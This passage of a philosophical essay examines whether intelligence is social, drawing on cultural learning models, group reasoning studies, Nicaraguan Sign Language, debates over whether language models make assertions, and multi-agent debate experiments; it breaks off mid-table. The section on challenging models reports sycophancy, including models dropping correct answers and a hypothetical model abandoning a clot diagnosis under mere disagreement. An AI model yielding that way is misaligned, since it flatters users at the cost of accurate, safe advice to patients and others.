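If skills depend on learning from others, the number of available teachers and learners may matter. Henrich modelled this in 2004. In each generation everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most copies are worse than the original. The average skill then changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where:

- $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short of the original;
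- $\beta$ is how much copies vary, through luck or insight;
- $N$ is the number of learners.

In Henrich's model of cultural learning, learners copy a highly skilled teacher, and most end up less skilled than the teacher. A large population is more likely to include someone who surpasses the teacher. The number of learners needed to keep the skill from declining depends on $\alpha$, how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher, and $\beta$, how much learners vary. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, 84 learners are enough, but if it is seven times $\beta$, the population needs more than 600. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians, whom rising seas had cut off from Australia, apparently stopped making bone tools and fitted clothing.

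In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfishing tools of ten Pacific island societies and found that larger societies tended to have more kinds of tools. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the Trobriand Islands had fewer kinds than Tikopia, despite having more than five times as many people. Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which players designed virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of 2 to 16. The larger groups were better at preserving the complicated designs.

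Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged this argument in 2016. They pointed out that people in small societies learn many skills from their parents rather than from the most skilled person on the island, and that the benefit of a larger population depends heavily on people learning from the most skilled. Among hunter-gatherers, population size also does not predict how complex toolkits are. Their complexity seems more closely related to the risk of going hungry. The Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. The experiment shows that group size can matter when players are free to copy the best design, but the historical evidence doesn't establish that people in the past usually did so.

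### Reasoning in company

In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most choose E alone, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

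David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to American students in 1998. Only 3 of the 32 who worked alone got it right, compared with 15 of 20 groups of five or six. If 9% of students can solve the task alone, only about 40% of such groups, or 8 of the 20, should contain a solver, so groups following a clever member would probably not account for all 15 successes. The samples are small, but Moshman and Geil's analysis of the discussions also suggested that students built the solution together rather than through imitation or peer pressure.

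Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber use this result in their 2011 argumentative theory of reasoning. They propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves, persuade others and judge other people's justifications. If so, people would examine other people's arguments more carefully than their own. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to defend their answers to logical problems, then showing them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the switch rejected the argument.

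This is good evidence about how people reason today, though it can't establish what reasoning evolved for. People also don't always need a group to reason well. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version of the selection task whose rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and nearly three-quarters solved it alone. The students knew that rule well, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement, but they may also have found it easier to look for violations of a norm than for exceptions to a regularity.

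Giving and asking for reasons therefore seems to improve reasoning, as one would expect if Brandom were right about its importance. But a student who learns from her group why the 7 matters can turn over the right cards by herself the next day, so she no longer needs the group for that problem, at least.

### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, claim that human intelligence is already "a collective property, not an individual one". One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. In their view, the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. The system accomplished something no scribe could, but keeping accounts is a narrow task, so the example does not show that general intelligence is a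 collective property.

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a group counterpart of *g*, the general factor in individuals' test scores. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and had each group do puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgments and negotiate. A single factor, which they called *c*, accounted for over 40% of the variation between groups. This factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of the members. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took roughly equal turns speaking.

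Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found almost the reverse in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, the members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking didn't matter. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and doubted that there was a general factor at all. In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and how well a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. Woolley was one of Riedl's co-authors, so the meta-analysis isn't independent, but its sample is much larger than the critics'.

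Even if *c* is real, it is a pattern in the differences between groups. A team that is good at puzzles would be likely to be good at negotiating too. This supports the idea that groups have abilities of their own, but it doesn't show that their members lack general intelligence individually. For human beings, the evidence supports a weak bearer claim, that groups as well as individuals can have general abilities, and gives little reason to say that only groups have them.

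### Growing up without a language

Children kept in isolation are poor evidence for the origin claim because they have usually also suffered abuse and hunger. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign are a better test, because they grow up in ordinary families but can't perceive the language around them.

Deaf children who are not exposed to a sign language invent gestures, known as homesign. In 1998 Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander reported on four such children in the United States and four in Taiwan. The children ordered their gestures in consistent ways, and the gestures of the two groups resembled each other more than they resembled those of the children's own mothers. Some of the structure of language can therefore develop without a model to copy, although each child had relatives to communicate with.

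Understanding number seems to depend more on other people. In a study published in 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had jobs, handled money and used only homesign. They could hold up the right number of fingers for one, two or three objects but were often slightly off for larger sets. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school didn't have this difficulty, and neither did deaf people who had learned a conventional sign language. For the four homesigners, Kripke's question about what someone means by "plus" hardly arises, because nobody had taught them the counting routine that addition depends on.

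In the late 1970s a new school in Managua brought many deaf children together for the first time. Teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish. In the playground and on the buses the children combined their homesigns into a shared system, and younger children who joined later turned it into Nicaraguan Sign Language. Ann Senghas and colleagues showed signers a cartoon in which a cat tumbles down a steep street. The oldest signers tended to show the tumbling and the descent in one movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Younger signers mostly made separate signs for tumbling and going down, which can be recombined to describe other events.

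So a language apparently needs a community to begin, but that community doesn't have to include existing speakers of the language. Brandom's harder question is whether a group of computers could give meanings to their own messages. The children are only a partial human precedent for this, because they already had families and a shared way of life.

The new language also affected how its users thought about other people. Jennie Pyers and Senghas reported in 2009 that the oldest signers, by then adults, did worse than younger signers on tests of predicting how someone with a false belief will act. When they were retested two years later, after learning more signs for thinking and knowing, they did better. The samples were small, but if the result is right, it casts doubt on Davidson's view that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of a belief. The older signers surely had beliefs about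 their work and their families, although failing such a test doesn't prove that they lacked the concept.

### Culture as training data

A computational theorist can accept almost all of this by treating the brain as a learning system and other people as the source of its data. On her view, teaching is a well-chosen sequence of examples, a protest at a wrong move is an error signal, and the procedure for preparing cassava is the result of a search over many generations. Evans and colleagues similarly describe language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social cognition. If such training is enough, a machine can owe its intelligence to other minds, as the origin claim requires, without having been anyone's companion.

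Tomasello might object that children learn by doing things with people who respond to them, rather than from records. The children in Managua created their language by using it with one another. This is a serious objection to the idea that a large enough library could replace an upbringing. But it concerns which data a learner needs, and the computational theorist can reply that a conversation is also data, which depends partly on what the learner does. Engineers can test whether machines also need such exchanges by training some with them and others without.

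The disagreement over whether participating in norms is part of intelligence would remain. A child who protests at the puppet's move treats it as wrong, and she is becoming a capable reasoner during the same years. Her participation in norms could be part of her intelligence, a cause of it, or another effect of the same development. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because no group of children becomes intelligent in the human way without taking part in any social practice.

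Isolating an adult would not help either. Alexander Selkirk, the sailor who probably inspired *Robinson Crusoe*, spent more than four years alone on a Pacific island, starting in 1704. He hunted goats and made clothes from their skins. His rescuers could hardly understand his speech at first, but he was plainly still intelligent. Everything they saw is consistent with both views. A computational theorist will say that he still had the abilities he had learned from other people, while a defender of the constitution claim will say that he was still an English speaker whom others could hold to his word when he came home.

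## Whether language models take part in giving and asking for reasons

Language models are a more useful test of the constitution claim than children, because the models are plainly capable but people dispute whether they take part in any social practice.

Suppose a doctor describes a patient whose calf has been swollen and painful since knee surgery a week ago, and a language model answers that the most likely cause is a blood clot. The doctor replies that it looks like a pulled muscle to her, and the model apologises and changes its diagnosis, although she gave it no new information. In a second version, she replies that an ultrasound found no clot, and the model withdraws the diagnosis for that reason. Both conversations look like a claim followed by a challenge and a retraction, but philosophers disagree about whether the model has claimed or retracted anything.

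### Asymmetric communication

Fenoglio thinks language models neither give nor ask for reasons. He calls their exchange with people asymmetric communication because only people judge correctness, only people answer for the consequences, and an output has no standing until somebody takes it up. A model's diagnosis isn't a move in any conversation if nobody reads it. If the doctor reads and rejects it, it becomes a discarded move, because rejecting it is an act of scorekeeping.

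Fenoglio still counts the exchange as communication, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication is complete when the receiver understands an utterance, whatever was going on in the sender. Elena Esposito extended this idea to algorithms, arguing that an algorithm can contribute to a conversation if people can interpret its output and can't fully predict it.

A more capable model would be right more often, but the doctor would still have to judge its answers and take responsibility for acting on them. According to Fenoglio, greater capability only makes the output more persuasive, which makes it easier to forget who is responsible. He applies the same reasoning to models that report on themselves. In 2025 Jack Lindsey found that models could sometimes, but not reliably, report a concept he had inserted into their internal activity. Fenoglio argues that even a perfectly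 reliable report would show only that an internal state had caused some words, not that anyone had made a commitment. He still allows that future institutions might give machines a place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

The uptake condition does less to separate machines from people than it seems to, because on Luhmann's account a letter from a human doctor isn't communication either if nobody opens it. The correctness condition also needs support, because models correct people too. If the doctor types grams instead of milligrams and the model points this out, Fenoglio has to say that the correction has no standing until the doctor accepts it. But a nurse's correction would have standing even if the doctor ignored it. The difference must be that the nurse is a responsible colleague and the model isn't, so the argument depends mostly on accountability.

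### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) adopt Brandom's view of assertion as an act for which the speaker is responsible. Most philosophers who have considered the matter think machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If they are right, machines can't assert anything, so the model's diagnosis isn't testimony. It can justify treating the patient only if a person vouches for it.

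The gap arises because the person who vouches may be unable to check the diagnosis, or may never have agreed to vouch for it. Sparrow and Flenady think people rarely notice the gap because a manufacturer, regulator or colleague has usually vouched for a machine before they use it. A community can decide who is qualified to vouch, perhaps a doctor with a record of sound judgment who has watched the system for years. But the gap never closes permanently, because the community may later find that it was wrong to trust her, as a court may overturn an earlier decision.

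They deny that machines can be responsible because, they argue, responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse and suffer punishment. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices, and they think we would have no idea how to do this with something that looked like a filing cabinet. They acknowledge that this is controversial and say that their argument would work with any other reason for denying machines responsibility. But somebody who thinks a machine could be responsible has no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

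Sparrow and Flenady also say that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless somebody vouches for them. This is hard to reconcile with their view of Brandom's parrot, whose reliable squawk is a reason to think something red is nearby. A doctor who has seen scans confirm 95 of a model's last 100 diagnoses has good evidence for the next one. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that the conclusion is then the doctor's, and that "the machine said so" might excuse a mistake but wouldn't justify the treatment. That explains well who has to answer for the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis had no meaning before the doctor adopted it.

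They have a separate argument about meaning. A chatbot can say that red things are coloured, but it can't stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop, so they doubt that it has the concept of red. But driverless cars stop at red lights, and engineers could connect a language model to one. The only remaining difference would be that the model can't be held responsible, which was already a premise, so the argument adds nothing to it.

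### Assertion, proto-assertion and make-believe

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, which Sambrotta summarises and defends, argues that chatbots simulate assertion. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having committed herself to something and expect her to do better. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts the probabilities it assigns to words. On this view, the model is sensitive to which words usually come after others, but not to which claims follow from others.

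Other philosophers have proposed ways in which chatbots might make assertions or something close to them, and Sambrotta reports why the paper rejects these proposals. One is that a chatbot makes assertions on somebody else's behalf, as a press officer does. The paper replies that in most conversations nobody can identify the person the chatbot speaks for. This is true of many casual uses, but a hospital that issued a system's advice under its own name would be easy to identify.

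Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne suggested in 2024 that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which makes them roughly comparable to young children who are still learning to talk. The paper objects that a child partly grasps the norms of inference, whereas a model follows different, statistical norms. But a statistical process can still track inferences. If a model reliably dropped its diagnosis of a clot when the scan was clear and kept it when the doctor merely disagreed, it would be responding to the difference between a reason and a contradiction. The statistics would explain how the model does this, just as facts about neurons explain how the doctor does.

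Sambrotta is more sympathetic to the idea that people who talk to a chatbot are playing make-believe, treating its output as if someone had asserted it. He adds the term "degenerate speech acts" for outputs that have the form of an assertion but lack a speaker who can take on the commitment. Similarly, a wedding fails if the person conducting it has no authority to marry people, even if every word is right.

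Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think that models trained to be accurate may meet the first condition but that none yet meets the second. Their view does not rule out all machine assertion. Whether a machine could make assertions depends on what would count as sanctioning it, and engineers could try to build one that people could sanction.

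### Conforming to norms and taking part in them

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A program that labels pictures of tigers "tiger" conforms, while a participant can also explain why she used the word and question whether someone else used it correctly. If you call a leopard a tiger, I can tell you that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, and you can dispute what I say. People may even dispute the norm itself. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of an import tax, although botanists call them fruit.

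This process mostly takes place through what linguists call repair, in which speakers deal with a misunderstanding or a mistake. Schlangen cites a study of several languages that found an attempt at repair about every 1.4 minutes. In 2022 he thought that language systems could only conform, because their developers trained them for accuracy. But he also thought a system would come closer to meaningful language if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and responded to corrections. Many current models do some of this, so researchers can test his account. He still holds that an organisation must take responsibility for its system's commitments, since the system can't suffer the consequences.

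Arai and Tsugawa think that training already gives models a kind of normative practice. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. For each comparison it tries to minimise

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

where $r_w$ is its score for the answer people preferred and $r_l$ is its score for the other. If it gives the preferred diagnosis 2 and the other 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it gives them the opposite scores, the loss is about 1.31, so training pushes it towards the human preference. Engineers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well, while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour.

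Arai and Tsugawa describe negative feedback as a form of sanction, the mechanism Brandom uses to explain how norms arise. A low score resembles the beating in his hut example rather than the exclusion from the festival, because it makes a kind of answer less likely without withdrawing any permission. A trainer could do the same to a parrot. So feedback alone shows that human assessments help shape what the model produces, but not that the model is answerable for anything.

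Arai and Tsugawa's theory of truth is less convincing. They propose that a chatbot's interactions with people determine whether what it says is correct. But they observe that if every "apples are red" in the training text were changed to "apples are rainbow-colored", a model would probably learn to say so. If the human raters agreed, the theory would seem to make the answer correct. Brandom avoids this result because he denies that a claim is true just because a community accepts it. Arai and Tsugawa discuss only text-only models without senses, and they leave open whether even these are sapient.

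### Sensitivity without responsibility

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that whether language models speak depends on which theory of language one applies. Paul Grice held that a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to believe it partly because they recognise that intention. Language models probably have no such intentions, so by his standard they don't speak. The answer is less certain under theories that explain meaning by causal contact with the world or by biological function. Leighton points out that these theories disagree about what else meaning requires but mostly agree about what models do. For example, if you ask a model about Paris and then explain that you meant Paris, Texas, it can start again with the right town.

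He calls such systems norm-sensitive, because they adjust their outputs to the norms of conversation, but denies that they are norm-responsible. A responsible speaker regards her claims as her own and feels obliged to defend them or give them up. Suppose a model outputs that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then revises its answer when you correct it. It may repeat the mistake in a new conversation, because your correction changed the text it was processing but not the model itself. Memory of past conversations wouldn't be enough to make it responsible. The model would also have to treat its earlier claims as its own commitments and deal with any contradictions.

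Leighton says that he is describing current systems, but also that the difference is conceptual, so better training won't remove it. These claims are hard to combine. Researchers could test part of what he asks for, such as whether a model that is shown last week's diagnosis defends it, revises it or ignores it. Forgetting a commitment doesn't cancel it either. A patient with amnesia may not remember borrowing money, but her friends can remember it for her. On Brandom's account, she is still committed because somebody keeps score and she would have to respond if they brought it up.

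### What models do when people challenge them

In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. The challenges ranged from simple contradiction to arguments with citations. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, from wrong to right in 43.5% and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Fanous and colleagues call both changes sycophancy, but a speaker should give up a mistake. The changes from right to wrong are more worrying. The models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when the challenge included citations, so they were at least responding to something that looks like a reason, even if it is a bad one.

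Also in 2025, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues asked models to choose between two answers to a factual question, then gave them advice that they were told came from another model. The models were less likely to change their answers when they could see their first answer than when the researchers hid it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with advice that agreed with it. So a model's earlier answer has some influence on what it does next. But people also stick to their choices out of habit or pride, so this isn't yet evidence of commitment in Brandom's sense.

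Models seem to be worse at repairing their own misunderstandings. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. In some conversations, the model received all the instructions for a task at the start, and in others it received them a little at a time. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to guess too early and then keep relying on the guess when later messages should have made them reconsider.

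*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Brandom's idea of keeping score. People and models debated British politics on a purpose-built platform that kept a list of each debater's commitments. A debater could make a claim, ask why, give a reason, ask a question, concede or retract. A debate ended when someone conceded the opponent's opening claim or withdrew their own. Otherwise, it ended in a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person was taking part.

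Thirteen computer science students and nine set-ups built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium took part in 192 debates. Crowdworkers then compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgments. All nine model set-ups ranked above every student. But when Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters by who won under the formal rules, the models fell substantially and the students were competitive with them.

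This is good evidence that sounding persuasive and holding a position are different abilities. It is weaker evidence that the models argued badly, because under these rules a debater can avoid losing by never conceding, so a model that gave up a weak claim would lose to a student who kept one. The crowdworkers also often disagreed with one another, and there were only a few students, who were not trained debaters.

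In the debates with human participants, GPT-4o classified each sentence as a claim, a reason or another move, and updated the list of commitments. It therefore did this bookkeeping for people as well as for other models. Fenoglio could compare it to a court stenographer, who records what others say but has no part in deciding the verdict. That reply is fair, because Robinson and colleagues had set the rules. But it means that the scorekeeping he reserves for people must involve authority over the score as well as the ability to keep it.

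All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better or worse when challenged. Better results would matter for Schlangen and Leighton, but not for Fenoglio.

### Two ways to withdraw a diagnosis

The accounts can now be applied to the doctor's two conversations.

| Account | The doctor merely disagrees, and the model gives way | The doctor reports a clear scan, and the model gives way |
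|---|---|---|
| Computational view | Poor reasoning, since nothing relevant has changed | Good reasoning |
| Fenoglio | The model retracts nothing; the doctor rejects one output and may accept another | The same |
| Sparrow and Flenady | Nobody has testified to either diagnosis unless a person vouches for it | The same, though the doctor now has a scan to cite |
| Sambrotta | A simulated retraction | A simulated retraction |
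| Schlangen | At most conformity, since the model appeals to no standard | Closer to participation if the model can explain why the scan matters |
| Arai and Tsugawa | Correct only if human feedback supports it | The same, though feedback is likelier to support it |
| Leighton | An adjustment to the conversation, without ownership of the claim | A norm-sensitive correction, still without ownership |

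In one of the two conversations, the model drops a possibly dangerous diagnosis to agree with the doctor, and in the other it responds to evidence. That difference matters to the patient. Fenoglio can call it a difference in output quality, but the model's social position is the same in both cases, and reliably telling evidence from pressure is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. His account may be right about who has made a commitment and still leave out much of what we want a theory of intelligence to explain.

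### Can evidence count against a criterion of position?

Fenoglio accepts that no behaviour could satisfy his criterion, and says that this is deliberate. He relies on Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as correct. Playing golf well doesn't show that someone belongs to a golf club, but the list of members does. Investigators could similarly find out whether a hospital lets others challenge a system, imposes sanctions on it and withdraws its right to give advice. Evidence about institutions can therefore show whether a system meets the criterion, but evidence about its ability can't, which is a problem if this is supposed to be a criterion of understanding or intelligence. Brandom is more permissive, since he accepts unrestricted conversation as a test of sapience.

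Institutions can also be wrong about who deserves standing. Before the American Civil War, many states didn't allow Black people to testify against white people. The courts were wrong partly because the excluded witnesses could do what testimony requires: they understood what they had seen and could have defended their accounts under questioning. Fenoglio can correctly point out that these witnesses gave and asked for reasons with their families and neighbours, so the courts had denied them only one position, but this doesn't explain why the courts were wrong. If ability can be a reason to give someone standing, then standing isn't independent of ability, and a defender of the criterion has to explain why a machine's abilities could never count in the same way.

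I don't think this shows that current models deserve standing. The witnesses could be harmed by a false accusation, punished for perjury and shamed by a lie, and I doubt that anything comparable is true of a language model. But these are facts about the witnesses, not only about how other people treated them.

### Children who answer before they understand

Children are a difficult case for a criterion of position because adults hold them to norms they haven't yet mastered. Schlangen cites a 1986 study by Roberta Golinkoff, in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to some kind of repair. When a toddler calls a cat a "dog", adults treat it as a mistake and tell her the right word. She already has something like a place in the practice, although she can't defend what she said.

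Sparrow and Flenady discuss Brandom's example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire. She doesn't grab her favourite toy and run, and Brandom concludes that she doesn't grasp what she has said. But her parents correct her and expect her to learn, so if she still lacks understanding, having that social position isn't enough for it. She also needs abilities, such as knowing what a fire would mean for her toys. Tests of what a language model infers and does would then be relevant to whether it understands, even if they couldn't settle the question.

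A defender could instead say that the child understands a little only because adults have begun to treat her as a speaker. In that case, people who argue with a chatbot, correct it and expect better next time may be giving it a similar position. The defender can answer that adults treat the child as someone who will one day take responsibility for herself, and they are usually right. This is the best reason for treating her differently from a chatbot, but it is a prediction about her development. Whether a machine could develop in the same way depends on its abilities as well as on the people around it.

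## Whether groups of AI agents form collective intelligence and norms

When a doctor consults a language model, only a person can hold the model to what it says. Models that exchange messages might hold one another to what they say, and a group of them might have abilities that no member has. Groups of AI agents are therefore useful for testing the claim that general intelligence belongs to a group and not an individual (the bearer claim). Researchers can copy the agents, isolate them, or give one agent a whole group's resources, which they can rarely do with people.

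### Intelligence as a product of social organisation

Evans and colleagues think the usual picture of superintelligence, a single enormous mind that improves itself, is almost certainly wrong. In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group, not from better brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language allowed knowledge to accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than their members could. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions of agents. An agent with a hard problem would create copies of itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could create copies of its own.

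The importance of language and writing is hard to deny, but some of this history is disputed. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did, although brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence.

The history is a weaker guide to the future of AI. People need groups partly because they die, learn slowly and can pass on knowledge only by showing, talking or writing. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, and that identical copies can pool what they learn directly. Such a system would have less need for a group. It's also unclear whether an agent working with its own copies is a society. Programmers have long written procedures that call themselves to solve smaller parts of a problem, and people don't generally regard those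 as social.

### Voices in a chain of thought

The main evidence that Evans and colleagues cite is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the historical essay. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to several models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built from the same base. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for four conversational behaviours in the text: asking and answering a question, shifting to another perspective, conflict between perspectives ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling them. Its counts agreed fairly well with those of a human rater.

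After adjusting for length, Kim and colleagues found that R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3 to ask and answer questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. To test whether such behaviour improves reasoning, they intervened in a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature was active on words that express surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and 65.7% of its appearances were in conversations.

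Kim and colleagues amplified this feature while the model played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more frequent. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

The effect is large, but a comparison makes it less clear that conversation caused it. Amplifying a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one. Amplifying the surprise feature also made the model check its results against the target much more often, which will help a solitary reasoner too. Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage", a much broader claim than an intervention on one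 small model playing one arithmetic game can support.

Training experiments provide some further support. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers in the right format, and it began to question itself and voice disagreement more often without being rewarded for it. They also trained some copies on dialogues between invented characters and others on monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies trained on dialogues got 38% of puzzles right and those trained on monologues got 28%. Dialogue therefore seems to be a good format to learn from, although a copy with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue group. All these models had already been trained on a great deal of human conversation, so the reward may have strengthened a habit they had learned from people, which fits the origin claim.

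It's harder to say whether several voices in one text amount to anything social. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. The voices do something like giving and asking for reasons, and Brandom allows that the members of a community could be programs inside one machine. But his scorekeepers keep separate accounts. Ben can correct Ann about the red cloth because he knows about the lamp and she doesn't, whereas the voices in a chain of thought share the same parameters and text. Also, the division into voices was Gemini's. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, Gemini matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers. So it can tell speakers apart when there are some, but this doesn't show that a chain of thought contains any.

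Whether or not these voices count as a community, their existence doesn't help the view that intelligence requires other participants. If they do count, so does a person arguing with herself, and Robinson Crusoe could satisfy the constitution claim alone on his island. If they don't, a single system can get some of the benefits of debate by running the right process, as the computational view would predict.

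### Debate and repeated sampling

To test the bearer claim on separate agents, researchers need to say what it would mean for a group to do better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence by the condition

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

where:

- $f_i(x)$ is how well agent $i$ does on task $x$ alone;
- $\mathcal{I}$ is the way the agents interact;
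- $g$ is how well the group does.

The group has to outperform its best member, but this condition ignores how much computation the group uses. Ten agents use about ten times as much computation as one, and a single agent might do equally well with ten attempts. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a "collaboration gain", $\Gamma = \Phi_M / \Phi_S$, where $\Phi_M$ is the group's performance and $\Phi_S$ is the best a single agent can do with the same resources. By this measure, collaboration has helped only if $\Gamma$ is greater than 1.

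Researchers have mostly applied this kind of comparison to debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The alternative is repeated sampling, in which one model answers the question many times independently and the most common answer is chosen. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that debate did worse than repeated sampling when both used the same number of responses. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small open models, comparing three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. The last column gives the collaboration gain calculated from their averages.

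| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Collaboration gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 1.01 |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 1.00 |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 1.00 |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 0.97 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer in every area except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. The only statistically significant difference between debate and the vote was in common sense, where the vote did better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, because the agents had to read one another's answers in every round.

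Variety among the agents did not help either. Ferreira and colleagues gave agents different personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and accuracy fell. It fell most when the personas were nearly identical, so the problem seems to have been the use of personas rather than their diversity. Teams of different models scored 1.04 points lower when they debated than when they simply voted.

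Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an agent's belief is a tally with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads the answers of five similar agents and adds a point for each. On average, three of the five are right, which makes the tally 9 to 6, or still 60%. Any one exchange may raise or lower the agent's belief in the right answer, but the expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. Voting, by contrast, improves accuracy, since a majority of five independent agents, each right 60% of the time, is right 68% of the time.

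The agents in this model count answers and ignore arguments, which are what the social-normative view considers important. If good reasons persuade more agents than bad ones do, debate can raise average accuracy. Choi and colleagues themselves improved debate by giving correct answers more influence. In the debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, agents changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. The first exchange raised the accuracy of mixed teams from 84.6% to 87.2%, but further rounds added nothing. The agents learned from one another, but independent attempts were at least as useful and used fewer resources.

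Debate among agents sometimes does harm. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents built from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. Agents that revised their answers alone were at least as accurate and used less than half as many tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents also matched or beat groups on questions that require combining several facts, when both were allowed the same number of thinking tokens. One reason, according to the paper, is that information can be lost whenever agents pass work to one another.

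A few results favour debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average. In *MADIAVE* (2025), agents had to infer product features that the descriptions did not state. Debate got 87.9% right, compared with 86.7% for voting with the same number of model calls.

These results contrast with the success of human groups on Wason's card task, perhaps because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The tests give every agent the same question and the same information, so no agent has knowledge the others lack, like Ben's knowledge of the lamp. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found the clearest benefits of debate where one side knew something the other didn't. Most of this evidence comes from small models, because the best models already score too high on standard tests to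 improve much. It counts against the idea that conversation automatically makes a group more intelligent than its members, but is less informative about groups whose members have different things to contribute.

### Two million agents on MoltBook

MoltBook is a social network where AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. Evans and colleagues mention it as an early glimpse of the society they expect. Li and colleagues tested it when it had more than two million agents, many running on leading models. They added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post three kinds of task.

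| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | What happened when agents replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard academic questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 of 35 discussions reached the right answer |
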